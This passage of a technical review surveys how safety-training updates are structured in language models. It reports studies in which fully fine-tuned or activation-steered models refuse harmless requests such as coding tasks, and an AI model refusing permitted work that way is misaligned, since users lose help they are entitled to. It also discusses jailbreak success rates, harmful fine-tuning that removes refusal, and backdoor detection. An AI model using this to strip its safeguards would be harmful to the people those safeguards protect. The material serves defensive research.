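The rank of a safety-training update can differ from the number of strong directions in WX, the trained matrix's outputs on harmful prompts. Suppose a matrix already responds to these prompts along fifty strong directions that encode topic and wording, and safety training adds a weaker one that triggers refusal. The update has rank 1, but the top fifty directions of WX existed before training. Now suppose instead that the matrix already had one direction that promotes refusal and fifty others that outweighed it, and training cancels those fifty. The outputs on harmful prompts now lie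 along a single direction, although the update has rank 50.

*LSSF* (2026), which builds on ActSVD to restore safety after fine-tuning, argues, with a proof, that the best low-rank approximation of a weight matrix W on safety data shares its subspace with the safety update ΔW. The examples above show that this cannot hold for every W and ΔW, so the claim must depend on a further assumption about how training changes the weights.

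Zhong and Raghunathan use the singular directions of ΔW to detect backdoors, which are hidden triggers that bypass a model's safety training. When they used the directions of W instead, detection was unreliable, perfect for some models and close to random for others.

### Is the update as selective in larger models?

Jain and colleagues included safe inputs when they trained small models to refuse unsafe ones. *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* instead trained 7- and 8-billion-parameter chat models on about 4,000 jailbreak prompts paired with refusals, without any harmless requests.

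Full fine-tuning of Llama 3.1 8B reduced the success rate of a set of jailbreaks from 18.3% to 0.05%, but also lowered the model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, from 54.5 to 9.3. On manual inspection, models trained this way often refused harmless requests. LoRA reduced the jailbreak success rate to 0.45% and left the MMLU score at 53.5. It also changed the model's internal activations less on harmless prompts and more on jailbreaks than full fine-tuning did, even though its weight updates had a larger Frobenius norm in most layers.

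Training a model to refuse therefore does not automatically produce an update that responds only to harmful requests. Whether it does depends on the training data and, when the data contains only refusals, also on the training method. The size of ΔW is a poor guide to whether the update is selective in this way.

The same experiments complicate the finding that safety updates use new directions, because full fine-tuning produced the high overlaps with the original weights mentioned earlier. But those overlaps are for read directions, whereas Jain and colleagues compared write directions. LoRA's overlaps were much lower, typically below 0.1, which is not far from chance. Two random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions have a typical overlap of 1/64, or about 0.016, and the largest among all the pairs compared across a model would be around 0.06. LoRA's low overlaps therefore don't necessarily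 mean that training steered the update away from directions the model already used.

### What changes in the activations of a larger model?

Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment*, trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to handle several families of jailbreaks. For each layer, they fitted a map Mx + b that predicts the activation after training from the activation x before it. They then decomposed M − I, where I is the identity matrix. M describes the combined effect of all the weight updates up to that layer, so its rank is not the rank of any ΔW.

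The decomposition gave a few large directions and a long tail. After supervised training, the number of directions needed to reach a chosen share of the energy was 1 through the first ten layers, peaked around layer 20 and returned to 1 at the last layer. After DPO, the number kept rising through the last layer. These counts leave out the constant shift b and the size of the change, so a rank of 1 in an early layer may mean only that little changed there. The drop at the last layer may also reflect the task. According to the paper's appendix, the supervised version trained the model to label prompts as safe or unsafe, with only two possible answers, while DPO used full replies.

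The leading direction predicted refusal well in the later layers, and removing the one at layer 25 from the activations left the trained model unable to refuse. This resembles the single dominant direction in the small models. But smaller directions mattered too. One at layer 14 responded to words that frame a request as fiction and made refusal less likely. Removing another direction in that layer stopped the model from refusing one family of jailbreaks but not the others. Either removal raised perplexity on standard instruction data only slightly, from 6.59 to 7.04 for the layer-25 direction and to 7.32 for the layer-14 one. Perplexity before safety training was 7.10.

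Pan and colleagues confirm the earlier finding that one direction dominates, but correct the earlier picture by showing that this direction depends on several others. These detect particular features of a prompt, some of which have little to do with harm.

### A new refusal direction or an old one?

Safety training does not seem to create the refusal direction from scratch, even if it writes along new directions. Pre-trained models already refuse some harmful requests, and *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) extracts a refusal direction from base models too. Post-training changes this direction, and the base model's version has only a limited effect when researchers use it to steer later checkpoints.

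*Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) compares three training objectives on Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B. Each objective changed the base model's refusal direction, and the three resulting directions differed from one another. Some of them converged in the middle layers and diverged again late in the network. The objectives that showed this pattern varied by model.

*Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) seems to find the opposite. Across four model families, the refusal direction from a supervised fine-tuning checkpoint still worked after every further training method except one, which adds a steering vector during training to amplify refusal.

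Much of the disagreement probably comes from differences in the starting model and the measurement. The studies that found large changes started from a base model, while this one started from a checkpoint that had already undergone supervised fine-tuning. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* compares angles, while *Anatomy of Post-Training* tests whether adding the old direction still changes refusal. A direction can rotate by 60 degrees and still have half its length along the old one, which may be enough for steering to work. This evidence suggests that the early stages of post-training reshape the refusal direction more, and later safety training mostly builds on it.

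### Do refusal examples all push the same way?

The structure of an update also depends on whether different training examples change the weights in similar ways. *Safety at One Shot* (2026) examines the gradient, the matrix that gives the direction of a single training step. In LLaMA-2-7B-Chat, the gradients for refusal examples had a few large singular values and many small ones in all seven kinds of weight matrix. The gradient from one general refusal example was also very similar to the gradient from a whole batch.

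The low rank is partly a result of how gradients are computed. For any weight matrix, the gradient is a sum of one rank-1 term per token, so a single example of 100 tokens cannot give a rank above 100, even in a matrix with 4,096 dimensions. The similarity between gradients from different examples is more informative. It suggests that refusing quite different requests requires nearly the same change to the weights, perhaps because the replies are so alike.

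A full training run adds up hundreds or thousands of such steps, and the gradient changes as the model learns. The final update can stay close to low rank if the steps keep pointing the same way, but if they drift, it can have many substantial directions even though each step had only a few.

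## How few directions are enough to install refusal?

If refusal examples push the weights in similar directions, a low-rank update might be enough to make a model refuse. Researchers have tested this by cutting a finished update down to its largest directions, by training rank-1 adapters, and by adding a rank-1 matrix to the weights without any training. Each approach worked in at least some models. But the approaches use very different numbers of directions across the network, and the evidence that the resulting models refuse only harmful requests is uneven.

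### Cutting a finished update down

Perin and colleagues aligned the LLaMA-2-7B base model with DPO on 65,600 examples, then added only the top k directions of each matrix's update to the base weights. They tested k = 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 and 8, and 6 was the smallest of these values that was enough to install refusal. Three directions per matrix were enough for a LLaMA model aligned with 22,500 examples and for two aligned versions of Mistral-7B.

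These numbers are approximate. The sweep skipped k = 5, so the minimum for the first model could be five. The judge, GPT-4o mini, rated each reply from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as harmful. Perin and colleagues stress that the result isn't deterministic, because the judge's ratings can vary.

With six directions per matrix, the truncated update contains 1,344 singular directions in total, because LLaMA-2-7B has seven matrices in each of its 32 layers (7 × 32 × 6). The sweep measures only harmful answers, so we don't know from it whether the truncated model still handles harmless questions well. It also doesn't test the rest of the update, which holds at least 85% of the energy. If the rest also made the model safe on its own, the top six directions in each matrix would be sufficient but not necessary.

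### Making the top directions larger

Perin and colleagues used these ranks to decide which directions to strengthen. Their method, low-rank extrapolation or LoX, sets the weights to

W_LoX = W_base + ΔW + α P_k(ΔW),

where P_k(ΔW) is the update cut down to its top k directions. This multiplies the k largest singular values by 1 + α and leaves the others alone. With k = 6 and α = 1.25, the top six become 2.25 times as large.

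The goal is refusal that survives later fine-tuning. The table gives the LLaMA model's rate of harmful answers after further training on five datasets.

| Later fine-tuning data | Without LoX | With LoX |
|---|---|---|
| Grade-school mathematics | 11% | 0% |
| Alpaca | 32% | 9% |
| Dolly | 52% | 7% |
| 100 harmful examples | 63% | 9% |
| 10 examples of total obedience | 84.3% | 42.3% |

The last row is an average of three runs, and with LoX those runs gave 12%, 38% and 77%.

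The protection depended on k. With α = 1, the rate after the obedience examples was 46.7% for k = 6, 7.3% for k = 100, 58.0% for k = 500 and 84.7% for the full update. Doubling the top 100 directions therefore gave much more protection than doubling the whole update, which gave none. On Alpaca, six directions worked best. So the number of directions that is enough for refusal can differ from the number that makes refusal hardest to remove.

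LoX lowered the LLaMA model's helpfulness score from 2.08 to 1.79 on a five-point scale and shortened some of its refusals to a bare "No". In the LLaMA model aligned with less data, it also raised the rate of harmful answers after fine-tuning on the obedience examples from 69.3% to 81.3%. In the model aligned with more data, weaker settings with k = 6 raised the rate from 84.3% without LoX to 97.6% at α = 0.5 and 93.6% at α = 0.75.

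### Training with rank 1

Truncation starts from an update training has already found, whereas training a rank-1 adapter tests whether the optimizer can find a good enough update with only one direction per matrix.

Xue and Mirzasoleiman trained rank-1 adapters on the MLP matrices of three reasoning models with 7, 8 and 14 billion parameters, which DeepSeek had trained to imitate its larger R1 model. The adapters made the models about as safe as full fine-tuning did, measured with Llama Guard on 310 harmful prompts, and a second set of prompts gave the same pattern. Full fine-tuning lowered accuracy in mathematics, science and coding, while the adapters mostly kept it close to the original level, with a few small drops, for example in the 14-billion-parameter model's coding.

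Xue and Mirzasoleiman ran full fine-tuning for 5 epochs (passes through the data) and trained the adapters for 10, at the same learning rate. They report the safety and accuracy of the checkpoint from every epoch, so the adapters had twice as many chances to reach a good combination. This weakens the claim that LoRA gives a better trade-off between safety and accuracy. It matters less for the question of rank, because a rank-1 adapter did reach a high level of safety, however long it took.

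The comparison between ranks has a different problem, which is that changing the rank also changes the scale of each component. LoRA multiplies BA by α/r, and α was 16 throughout, so the factor is 16 at rank 1 and 4 at rank 4. This difference could account for some of rank 1's small advantage in mathematics.

The task was also a very simple form of refusal. Every training reply was the same one-sentence thought, that the model should not answer the question, followed by a refusal. A model that has to explain its reasons or answer the acceptable part of a request might need a larger update.

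### How much does a rank-1 adapter contain?

The 14-billion-parameter model has 48 layers, and the adapters changed all three MLP matrices in each. That makes 144 rank-1 components, each with its own read and write direction.

Xue and Mirzasoleiman then tried adapting fewer matrices. Adapting only the up matrices, with 48 components, often matched adapting the up, gate and down matrices together, and did better on coding. Adapting only the gate or only the down matrices did worse. Restricting the up-matrix adapters to layers 17–32 gave similar results in mathematics and science and slightly worse results in coding. This left 16 components, or about 300,000 trained parameters in a 14-billion-parameter model.

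Layers 5–20 and layers 25–40 both gave noticeably worse trade-offs. Both ranges overlap with the middle one, and only layers 21–24 are unique to it. Either those four layers are especially important or the adapter needs layers from both sides of them.

The weak result for down matrices is a little surprising. A rank-1 update to a down matrix adds multiples of one fixed direction to the residual stream, which seems the most direct way to push a model towards refusing. The more successful up-matrix updates pass through the gate first, so the direction they add can change from token to token. Sixteen such components could do more than switch on a single refusal direction.

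Higher ranks clearly helped in one study, *Interpretable Safety Alignment via SAE-Constructed Low-Rank Subspace Adaptation* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025). Its method, SAILS, uses a sparse autoencoder to find features that differ between safe and unsafe replies, and initializes the adapters' write directions from those features. SAILS adapts only the attention output matrix, and in Gemma-2-2B only in four layers, so a rank-1 adapter there has four components, one per layer.

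| Rank | Components | Replies judged safe | Replies judged fully harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 86.2% | 13.0% |
| 4 | 16 | 91.5% | 11.2% |
| 8 | 32 | 92.2% | 8.6% |
| 16 | 64 | 96.8% | 2.6% |
| 32 | 128 | 92.4% | 6.6% |

The original model scored 52.8%, compared with 87.6% for an ordinary rank-16 adapter and 89.2% for full fine-tuning. Four components came within three points of full fine-tuning, although 64 did much better. A higher rank may help partly because of the method itself, since the rank also determines how many autoencoder directions the adapter starts with.

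Wang and colleagues explain the improvement by arguing that safety occupies a subspace of several dimensions, which a single direction cannot recover. They prove a theorem to this effect, but the theorem assumes that the subspace has at least two dimensions, so it doesn't establish whether that is true of refusal.

*Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* found that rank had only a slight effect on LoRA refusal training, though very large ranks could weaken the safety gain and very small ones could reduce general performance more. The best rank for a 14-billion-parameter model was 16. This may not contradict the rank-1 result for a model of the same size, because the starting models, training data and tests were all different. Comparing ranks across studies also requires knowing how many matrices each adapter changes.

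### Why might a small update spare other abilities?

Xue and Mirzasoleiman offer an explanation based on linear regression. A single matrix W starts at Θ_base, the exact solution of a base task that represents reasoning. Training then fits W to a new task that represents refusal and has the solution Θ_new. The informative inputs for the two tasks lie in orthogonal subspaces, and each task's inputs also contain weak noise in all the other directions.

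Full fine-tuning converges to Θ_new and forgets the base task completely. During fine-tuning, the input directions that mattered for the base task carry only noise. Any weights on those directions add small errors to the output, so training removes them.

A low-rank adapter cannot remove as much. Let d(Θ) be the stable rank of Θ, r_new the rank of Θ_new, and C the loss of a model that always outputs zero. For an adapter of rank r, they derive

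loss on the new task ≥ C (1 − r/d(Θ_new)),

and, when r is at least r_new,

loss on the base task ≤ C (r − r_new)/d(Θ_base) + a small term.

The lower bound means that an adapter cannot learn a task with many more dimensions than its own rank. The upper bound means that surplus rank erases part of the base task, but only a small part if the base task is spread over many directions. With r = 4, r_new = 1 and d(Θ_base) = 100, the base loss is at most about 3% of C.

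The upper bound cannot hold in general, though. If the output is a single number, so that W is one column, a rank-1 adapter can make any change that full fine-tuning can. It forgets the base task just as completely, yet the bound gives a loss near zero. The proof relies on the assumption that an adapter must use separate directions to learn the new task and erase the old one, but one direction can do both if the tasks share outputs. Replacing r − r_new with r corrects the bound. This raises the example's limit from 3% to 4%, and the general conclusion still holds.

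In simulations with a new task of stable rank 1.2, a wide range of adapter ranks kept both losses low when the base task's stable rank was 118.5, but no adapter rank did when the base task's stable rank was also 1.2. The theory thus describes when LoRA should work if refusal is low-dimensional, but it doesn't provide evidence that refusal is low-dimensional.

Xue and Mirzasoleiman tested the theory on a real model by training Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct to refuse. They expected instruction following to be easier to damage than reasoning because they thought it involved fewer dimensions, and LoRA indeed no longer gave a good trade-off. But this model was also much smaller than the others, and they did not measure the dimension of either ability.

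Other results weaken the explanation. *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* also starts from instruction-tuned models, and LoRA worked well on them. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, LoRA cut the success rate of one set of jailbreaks from 40% to 8%, while the MMLU score fell only from 70.4 to 69.5. Model size may matter more than whether the model's main skill is reasoning or following instructions.

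### A rank-1 edit without training

Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025), in *Turning the Spell Around*, also show that a rank-1 update can be written by hand, using the refusal direction in a model's activations. They run the model on 50 pairs of harmful and harmless instructions and record the residual stream at one token position, typically the last token of the prompt. They subtract the mean for the harmless instructions from the mean for the harmful ones and scale the result to length one, which gives a direction ŝ. They choose the layer whose direction produces the most refusal of harmful prompts without changing the model's output on harmless ones too much.

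Their method, rank-one safety injection or ROSI, then changes every matrix W that writes to the residual stream:

W′ = W + α ŝ w̄ᵀ,

where w̄ is the average of the rows of W and α sets the strength. The update has a single singular direction, with u = ŝ, v = w̄/‖w̄‖ and, for positive α, σ = α‖w̄‖.

For an input x, the edit adds α(w̄ · x)ŝ to the output. Because w̄ is the average row of W, w̄ · x is the average entry of the original output Wx. The read direction w̄ therefore comes from the existing weights, not from comparing harmful and harmless prompts. If the entries of Wx average below zero, the edit pushes the output away from refusal. A 48-layer model has at least 96 edited matrices, but they all write along the same ŝ, so this update uses the fewest write directions of those discussed here.

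Abu Shairah and colleagues tested this edit on nine chat models. It raised every model's refusal rate on 550 harmful prompts, as judged by Llama Guard. The rate rose from 81.3% to 99.5% in Yi-6B-Chat and from 79.5% to 92.7% in Llama-3.2-1B, though several other models were already above 98% before the edit. The edit also cut the success rate of one set of jailbreaks on Qwen2.5-7B from 90.7% to 36.7%. MMLU scores changed by at most 0.6 points.

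ROSI probably improves refusal so selectively because the models already detect harm, which the edit itself does not do. On this view, ROSI strengthens a mechanism that earlier training built. By construction, harmful prompts lie further along ŝ than harmless ones on average, so a moderate push can move borderline harmful prompts past the point where the model refuses, while most harmless prompts stay short of it.

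Abu Shairah and colleagues also report that ROSI restores refusal in "uncensored" models, which were fine-tuned to ignore safety. They attribute this to safety directions that remain in those models. Rank-1 training may work partly for a similar reason, since even base models have a refusal direction. The rank needed to install refusal may therefore depend partly on what the starting model already has, and a model with no concept of harm might need a much larger update.

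### Does the model still answer harmless requests?

A harder test is whether a small update makes a model refuse harmful requests but still answer harmless ones, especially those on similar topics.

Kasliwal, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *C-Δθ Circuit Restricted Weight Arithmetic for Selective Refusal*, ran this test on six chat models and five categories of harm. One of their baselines, activation steering, adds a refusal vector to the residual stream for every prompt while the model runs. It produced refusal rates of 39.4% to 92.4% on harmful prompts, but also 22.2% to 68.0% on harmless ones. A single direction is often enough to produce refusals, but selective refusal also requires a way to apply it only to harmful prompts.

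In their own method, they fine-tune one copy of the model to refuse and another to comply, then add the difference between the two to the original weights. In both copies, they change only the 15% or 20% of MLP channels that seem to matter most for refusal. Each channel is one column of a down matrix, so the update depends only on the matching entries of the MLP's inner vector. The table compares the methods on prompts about crime.

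| Model and method | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B, activation steering | 90.2% | 68.0% |
| Gemma-3-4B, selected channels | 90.8% | 2.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, all channels | 86.0% | 15.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, selected channels | 83.6% | 2.6% |

Selecting channels did not always help. For sexual content in Llama-3.1-8B, it raised the refusal rate on harmless prompts from 3.8% to 7.2%. All of these results come from single runs.

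This update is sparse, but it isn't necessarily low-rank. A fifth of the channels in Llama-3.1-8B averages nearly 2,900 per layer, and the update to a down matrix can have a rank as high as the number of channels selected in that layer, up to the matrix's limit of 4,096. So a method can produce selective refusal without being low-rank. The failures of activation steering also show that using a single direction doesn't guarantee selective refusal.

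ROSI did fairly well on a simpler check, which measured compliance with 512 ordinary instructions from Alpaca. Compliance fell by 7.2 points in Qwen2.5-0.5B and by about 3 points in Llama-3.2-1B, and changed by less than 2 points in the other seven models. But few of these instructions are likely to resemble harmful requests, so a set like XSTest would be a harder test.

The evidence on rank-1 training is weaker. Xue and Mirzasoleiman included no harmless requests in their training data, and they tested harmless prompts only with the reasoning benchmarks. High scores on those benchmarks show that the adapters did not make the models refuse mathematics problems, but they are weak evidence of how the models would treat harmless questions that sound harmful, such as how to kill a computer process.

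The benchmarks did reveal over-refusal in the fully fine-tuned models, which often refused coding tasks unless the test software supplied the opening words of an answer, according to the paper's appendix. Xue and Mirzasoleiman removed those opening words to make the comparison fairer. Some of the measured drop in coding accuracy after full fine-tuning may therefore reflect refusals rather than lost coding ability, and part of the rank-1 adapters' advantage may be that they wrongly refuse less often.

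A high safety score can also come partly from replies that hardly count as refusals. In one example from Wang and colleagues, a model trained with SAILS responded to a request about drug smuggling by asking who the user's favourite superhero was. They list such changes of topic among the model's ways of refusing. The reply is harmless but poor evidence that the adapter installed a mechanism for recognizing and declining harmful requests.

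### Enough is not the same as used

"Rank 1 suffices" means that some update with one direction per matrix produces the behaviour. It doesn't describe the update that training finds when nothing limits the rank. When Xue and Mirzasoleiman used full fine-tuning on the same refusal data, the updates to most matrices had a stable rank of 40 to 100, so the largest direction held only about 1% to 2.5% of the energy.

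Two updates with very different ranks can even do the same thing to the prompts that matter. Suppose one matrix's update has fifty singular values, all slightly different but close to 1, and harmful prompts have the same component a along each of its read directions. The update then adds approximately

a(u₁ + u₂ + … + u₅₀)

to the output. Now take a rank-1 update with a singular value of 1 that reads along v₁ + … + v₅₀ and writes along u₁ + … + u₅₀, with both sums scaled to length one. It adds the same vector. One update has a stable rank of about 50 and the other has a stable rank of 1, but on these prompts they are practically identical.

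Training a rank-1 adapter would show that one direction is enough to install refusal, but truncating the larger update would not. Keeping only the top direction of that update leaves a fiftieth of the original push, so the model would probably stop refusing, and a researcher might conclude that refusal needs dozens of directions.

In the regression model, the full fine-tuning update is Θ_new − Θ_base, and its rank is at least the rank of Θ_base, even if the new task has rank 1. Most of its directions would then only erase the old task. Real fine-tuning stops long before it erases the old task completely, and its updates also spread across directions for reasons that depend on the optimizer.

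Adapters also tend to use their full rank. *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* describes adapters of ranks 4, 8, 12, 16 and 20, all trained on the same refusal data for Llama 3.1 8B. The number of non-negligible singular values matched each adapter's rank, although the plot stops at the twelfth value, so it can show the drop only for ranks 4 and 8. Since the choice of rank made little difference to safety, many of these directions were probably unnecessary for refusal. The number of directions in an update therefore mostly reflects the rank that the developer chose.

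The truncation experiment by Perin and colleagues comes closest to measuring what unrestricted training relies on. Xue and Mirzasoleiman report the stable rank of the weight update for the fully fine-tuned 14-billion-parameter model, but not how the model behaves when only the update's top directions remain. Running the truncation test on that model would show whether its refusals also come from a few leading directions or from many small ones acting together.

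## Does removing an update's largest directions restore refusal?

Lee and colleagues took models that had lost their refusal through harmful fine-tuning, removed each update's leading directions, and checked whether the models refused again. The truncation experiments did the opposite, keeping the leading directions and dropping the rest. Removing the leading directions requires the model's weights from before and after fine-tuning, but not the fine-tuning data.

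### Taking out two directions per matrix

Each harmful fine-tune trained a rank-16 adapter on 5, 10, 25, 50 or 100 harmful prompts and replies, with three random seeds for each number of examples. In the main experiment, the adapters changed only the four attention matrices in each layer, and training lasted three epochs. For every adapted matrix, Lee and colleagues then set

W_repaired = W_fine-tuned − P_k(ΔW),

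where P_k(ΔW) is again the update cut down to its top k directions. In a 32-layer model, k = 2 removes 256 of the adapter's 2,048 directions.

The table gives refusal rates on AdvBench after the repair. The ranges cover all seeds and numbers of examples, except runs where fine-tuning had failed to remove refusal.

| Directions removed | Llama-3.1-8B | Tulu-3-8B | OLMo-2-7B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
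| Two at random | 0.00–0.14 | 0.00–0.06 | 0.00–0.26 | 0.00–0.26 |
| Top one | 0.04–0.98 | 0.94–1.00 | 0.98–1.00 | 0.88–1.00 |
| Top two | 0.76–1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Top four | 0.94–0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Removing the top two directions restored most or all of the refusal in every model, while removing two random directions never raised refusal above 0.26. In three of the models, removing one direction per matrix was nearly enough. In Llama-3.1-8B, removing one direction sometimes did almost nothing. Tulu-3-8B shares a base model with Llama-3.1-8B, so the difference between the two probably comes from their later training.

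The repaired models again refused most harmful prompts and rarely refused harmless ones. Over 12 runs on three of the models, the average refusal rate on AdvBench rose from 0.01 to 0.94, close to the original 0.955. On two other sets of harmful prompts, HarmBench and StrongREJECT, it recovered to 0.81 and 0.82, below the original 0.88 and 0.94. The refusal rate on the harmless questions of XSTest was 0.008, compared with 0.035 before harmful fine-tuning.

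Removing an update's largest directions can restore refusal only if the fine-tuned model still has what it needs to refuse. To check, Lee and colleagues fitted a linear classifier to the original models' activations and applied it unchanged to the fine-tuned ones. It still separated harmful prompts from harmless ones, with an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.995. (AUROC is the probability that a random harmful prompt scores higher than a random harmless one, so guessing gives 0.5.) A classifier given only the prompts' words reached about 0.84, so vocabulary explains part of the separation. Base models without safety training separated the prompts almost as well as their aligned versions. Harmful fine-tuning therefore seems to leave the distinction between harmful and harmless prompts largely intact in the activations, but to disrupt how the model uses it.

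### Direction or size?

The random control is a weak comparison because it removes much less of the update. In the Llama updates trained on 100 harmful examples, the top two directions held about 69% of the energy, while two chosen at random from the sixteen would hold 12.5% on average. Refusal might have returned simply because the update became smaller, and Lee and colleagues say this comparison doesn't isolate an effect of direction.

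The remaining fourteen directions together hold only 31% of the energy, so no other pair could serve as a matched control. An alternative is to shrink the whole update, which Lee and colleagues did in the same study as a control for a repair that projects updates onto an alignment subspace. They scaled each matrix's update to at most 17% of its original norm, keeping the relative sizes of its directions. In Llama-3.1-8B, with attention-only adapters and three epochs of training, this brought refusal back to between 0.28 and 0.70.

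Removing the top two directions from such an update leaves √0.31, or about 56%, of its norm, yet refusal returned to at least 0.76. This remainder was much larger than a shrunken copy of the whole update but did less damage to refusal, which suggests that size alone doesn't explain the effect of the leading directions. The small directions are too weak to suppress refusal by themselves, but we don't know whether the top two are enough. A more direct test would remove the other fourteen directions and see whether the model still fails to refuse.

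### Longer training makes the repair worse

Removing the largest directions restored less refusal when Lee and colleagues changed ordinary training settings on Llama-3.1-8B. They measured relative repair, the refusal rate after removal divided by the original model's rate. It was 0.99 for attention-only adapters and 0.74 for adapters that changed all seven matrices in each layer. Training the seven-matrix adapters for eight epochs instead of three lowered it to 0.35.

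The next table shows how the seven-matrix adapters change as training continues. Values are averages over three seeds, except the norm left after removal, which is estimated from the two averages before it as ‖ΔW‖ × √(1 − top-2 energy share).

| Epochs | Norm of update | Top-2 energy share | Norm left after removal | Participation ratio | Refusal after removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.202 | 50% | 0.14 | 6.19 | 0.85 |
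| 2 | 0.323 | 55% | 0.22 | 5.26 | 0.79 |
| 3 | 0.465 | 59% | 0.30 | 4.70 | 0.71 |
| 5 | 0.614 | 60% | 0.39 | 4.61 | 0.41 |
| 8 | 0.697 | 61% | 0.44 | 4.58 | 0.34 |

With more training, the participation ratio fell and the top two directions gained a larger share of the energy, so the update became more concentrated by both measures. But removing the largest directions worked much worse, so the greater concentration did not make the update easier to repair.

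One likely reason is that energy share is a relative measure. The top two directions grew fastest, but the others grew too, and the part left after removal roughly tripled in norm between the first epoch and the eighth. Once this remainder is large enough, it can suppress refusal on its own. An update with a low effective rank can therefore still contain many small directions that affect refusal.

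### The same loss of refusal with energy in all sixteen directions

Lee and colleagues also measured updates to Llama-3.1-8B that had almost equal singular values. These updates had a participation ratio of 15.6, close to the maximum of 16 for a rank-16 adapter. The table compares them with ordinary updates after five epochs and with a third group that had nearly the same norm as the first group but a more concentrated spectrum. All three groups come from training on 100 harmful examples.

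| | Ordinary | Small and concentrated | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norm of update | 0.61–0.62 | 0.22–0.23 | 0.23 |
| Participation ratio | 4.5–4.7 | 6.0 | 15.6 |
| Top-2 energy share | 60% | 41% | 15% |
| Refusal before removal | 0.00 | 0.02–0.06 | 0.00–0.02 |
| Refusal after removing top two | 0.26–0.66 | 0.72–0.94 | 0.00 |

The ordinary and spread updates removed refusal equally well, and Llama Guard rated 96% to 98% of the replies unsafe in both groups. After the repair, the spread group still had no refusals, and 94% to 98% of its replies were unsafe. The spread updates have sixteen nearly equal singular values, so removing the top two leaves 85% of the energy.

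Size doesn't explain why removal failed to restore refusal. The small and concentrated updates had the same norm, and removal mostly restored refusal in the two that had suppressed it. Removing the top two directions from a spread update leaves a norm of about 0.21, similar to the 0.22 left in an ordinary update after two epochs, but refusal was 0.00 for the spread update and 0.79 for the ordinary one.

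Less even spectra gave much the same result. With participation ratios down to about 13, relative repair stayed below 0.06. Harmful fine-tuning can therefore remove refusal without a concentrated update, at least in this model, even though ordinary training produced one with a participation ratio of 4.6. But even the spread updates had at most 16 directions per matrix, so they don't show what happens when the rank is unlimited.

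### Can the spectrum tell how many directions to remove?

Real fine-tuning data is more likely to contain a few harmful examples than to be entirely harmful. Lee and colleagues therefore trained attention-only adapters for Llama-3.1-8B on 100 examples, of which 5%, 15% or 35% were harmful, using three seeds per mixture. Removing the top four directions restored refusal to between 0.98 and 1.00 in all nine adapters without increasing refusals of harmless prompts.

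Removing four directions was often more than necessary. The smallest repairing rank is the fewest top directions whose removal brings refusal back to 80% of its original rate while the model keeps some of what it learned about the task. Removing one direction was enough in two of the nine runs, while six runs needed two and one run needed four. The participation ratio was a poor guide to this rank. The run that needed four directions had a ratio of 3.73, between the 3.54 and 3.87 of the two runs that needed one. The top-2 energy share was no better.

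Adapters trained on no harmful examples had participation ratios of 3.6 to 4.0, compared with 3.4 to 3.5 for adapters trained only on harmful ones. The concentration of these updates is therefore a weak indicator of whether the training data was harmful.

How much of the harmless task the models retain after the repair depends on the measure. At the smallest rank that restored refusal, the nine models kept 98% of the improvement in the probability they assigned to the reference answers. They kept only 28% of the improvement in ROUGE-L, which measures how closely the wording of a model's own answers matches the references. By ROUGE-L, the removed directions held most of what the adapter had learned about the task.

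The spectrum was also a poor predictor of failed repairs. Lee and colleagues built a detector based on the participation ratio divided by the adapter's rank, calibrated it on 75 harmless fine-tunes of Llama-3.1-8B, and tested it on 26 harmful fine-tunes that had removed refusal. In 14 of the 26, removing the top two directions left refusal below 80% of its original rate. The detector flagged three of these, all with spread updates. The other eleven scored 0.30 to 0.37, well within the range for harmless adapters.

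### Pruning whole matrices and single weights

In *S3LoRA*, Ao and Rumchurn (2025) treat a concentrated spectrum as a sign of danger. They normalize each matrix's update to reduce the influence of outliers, then rank the matrices by the largest singular value's share of the sum of the update's singular values. They delete the updates to the ten highest-ranked matrices. For Llama-2-7B-Chat fine-tuned on the harmless Alpaca dataset, this lowered the share of harmful prompts that the model answered without a refusal phrase from 25.3% to 4.8%.

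The result agrees with the finding that removing part of an update can restore refusal, but it doesn't establish that concentrated updates are the dangerous ones. The spread updates removed refusal completely, even though they would get the lowest possible scores on this index. Ao and Rumchurn list the assumed link between concentration and risk as a limitation.

*Safe Pruning LoRA* (Ao, Dong and colleagues, 2025) uses a different rule to choose which ten updates to delete, based on their distance from an alignment subspace. On Llama-2 models fine-tuned with 100 harmful examples among 1,000 harmless ones, the same failure rate fell from 80.8% to 7.2% when the harmless data was Alpaca and from 25.3% to 6.9% when it was dialogue summaries. In Ao and Rumchurn's comparison on harmless Alpaca data, the two rules gave similar rates, 4.8% and 5.6%. Perhaps the choice of updates matters less than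 deleting some of them. Deleting ten at random would test this, but neither paper reports doing so.

Repair can also work on individual entries of ΔW rather than whole directions or matrices. In *Separate the Wheat from the Chaff*, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2024) compare the sign of each entry with that of the corresponding entry in a safety vector, the difference between an aligned model's weights and those of a copy made unsafe by harmful fine-tuning. Among the entries with opposite signs, they reset those that matter most for refusal, and they adjust the remaining weights to protect the new task.

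After full fine-tuning of Llama-2-7B-Chat on grade-school mathematics, this raised the average safety score on harmful prompts from 80.1 to 99.6, while mathematics accuracy barely changed, from 43.1% to 42.9%. Randomly dropping entries left the safety score at 80.2, but that method enlarges the surviving entries to compensate, so it doesn't test the effect of shrinking the update. The entries that Wu and colleagues remove need not form a low-rank matrix, so success with singular directions doesn't mean that the harmful part of an update has to be low-rank.

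### What happens with backdoors?

Backdoor studies have tested removal in more detail, but their results may not carry over directly because behaviour that appears only with a trigger is narrower than a general loss of refusal.

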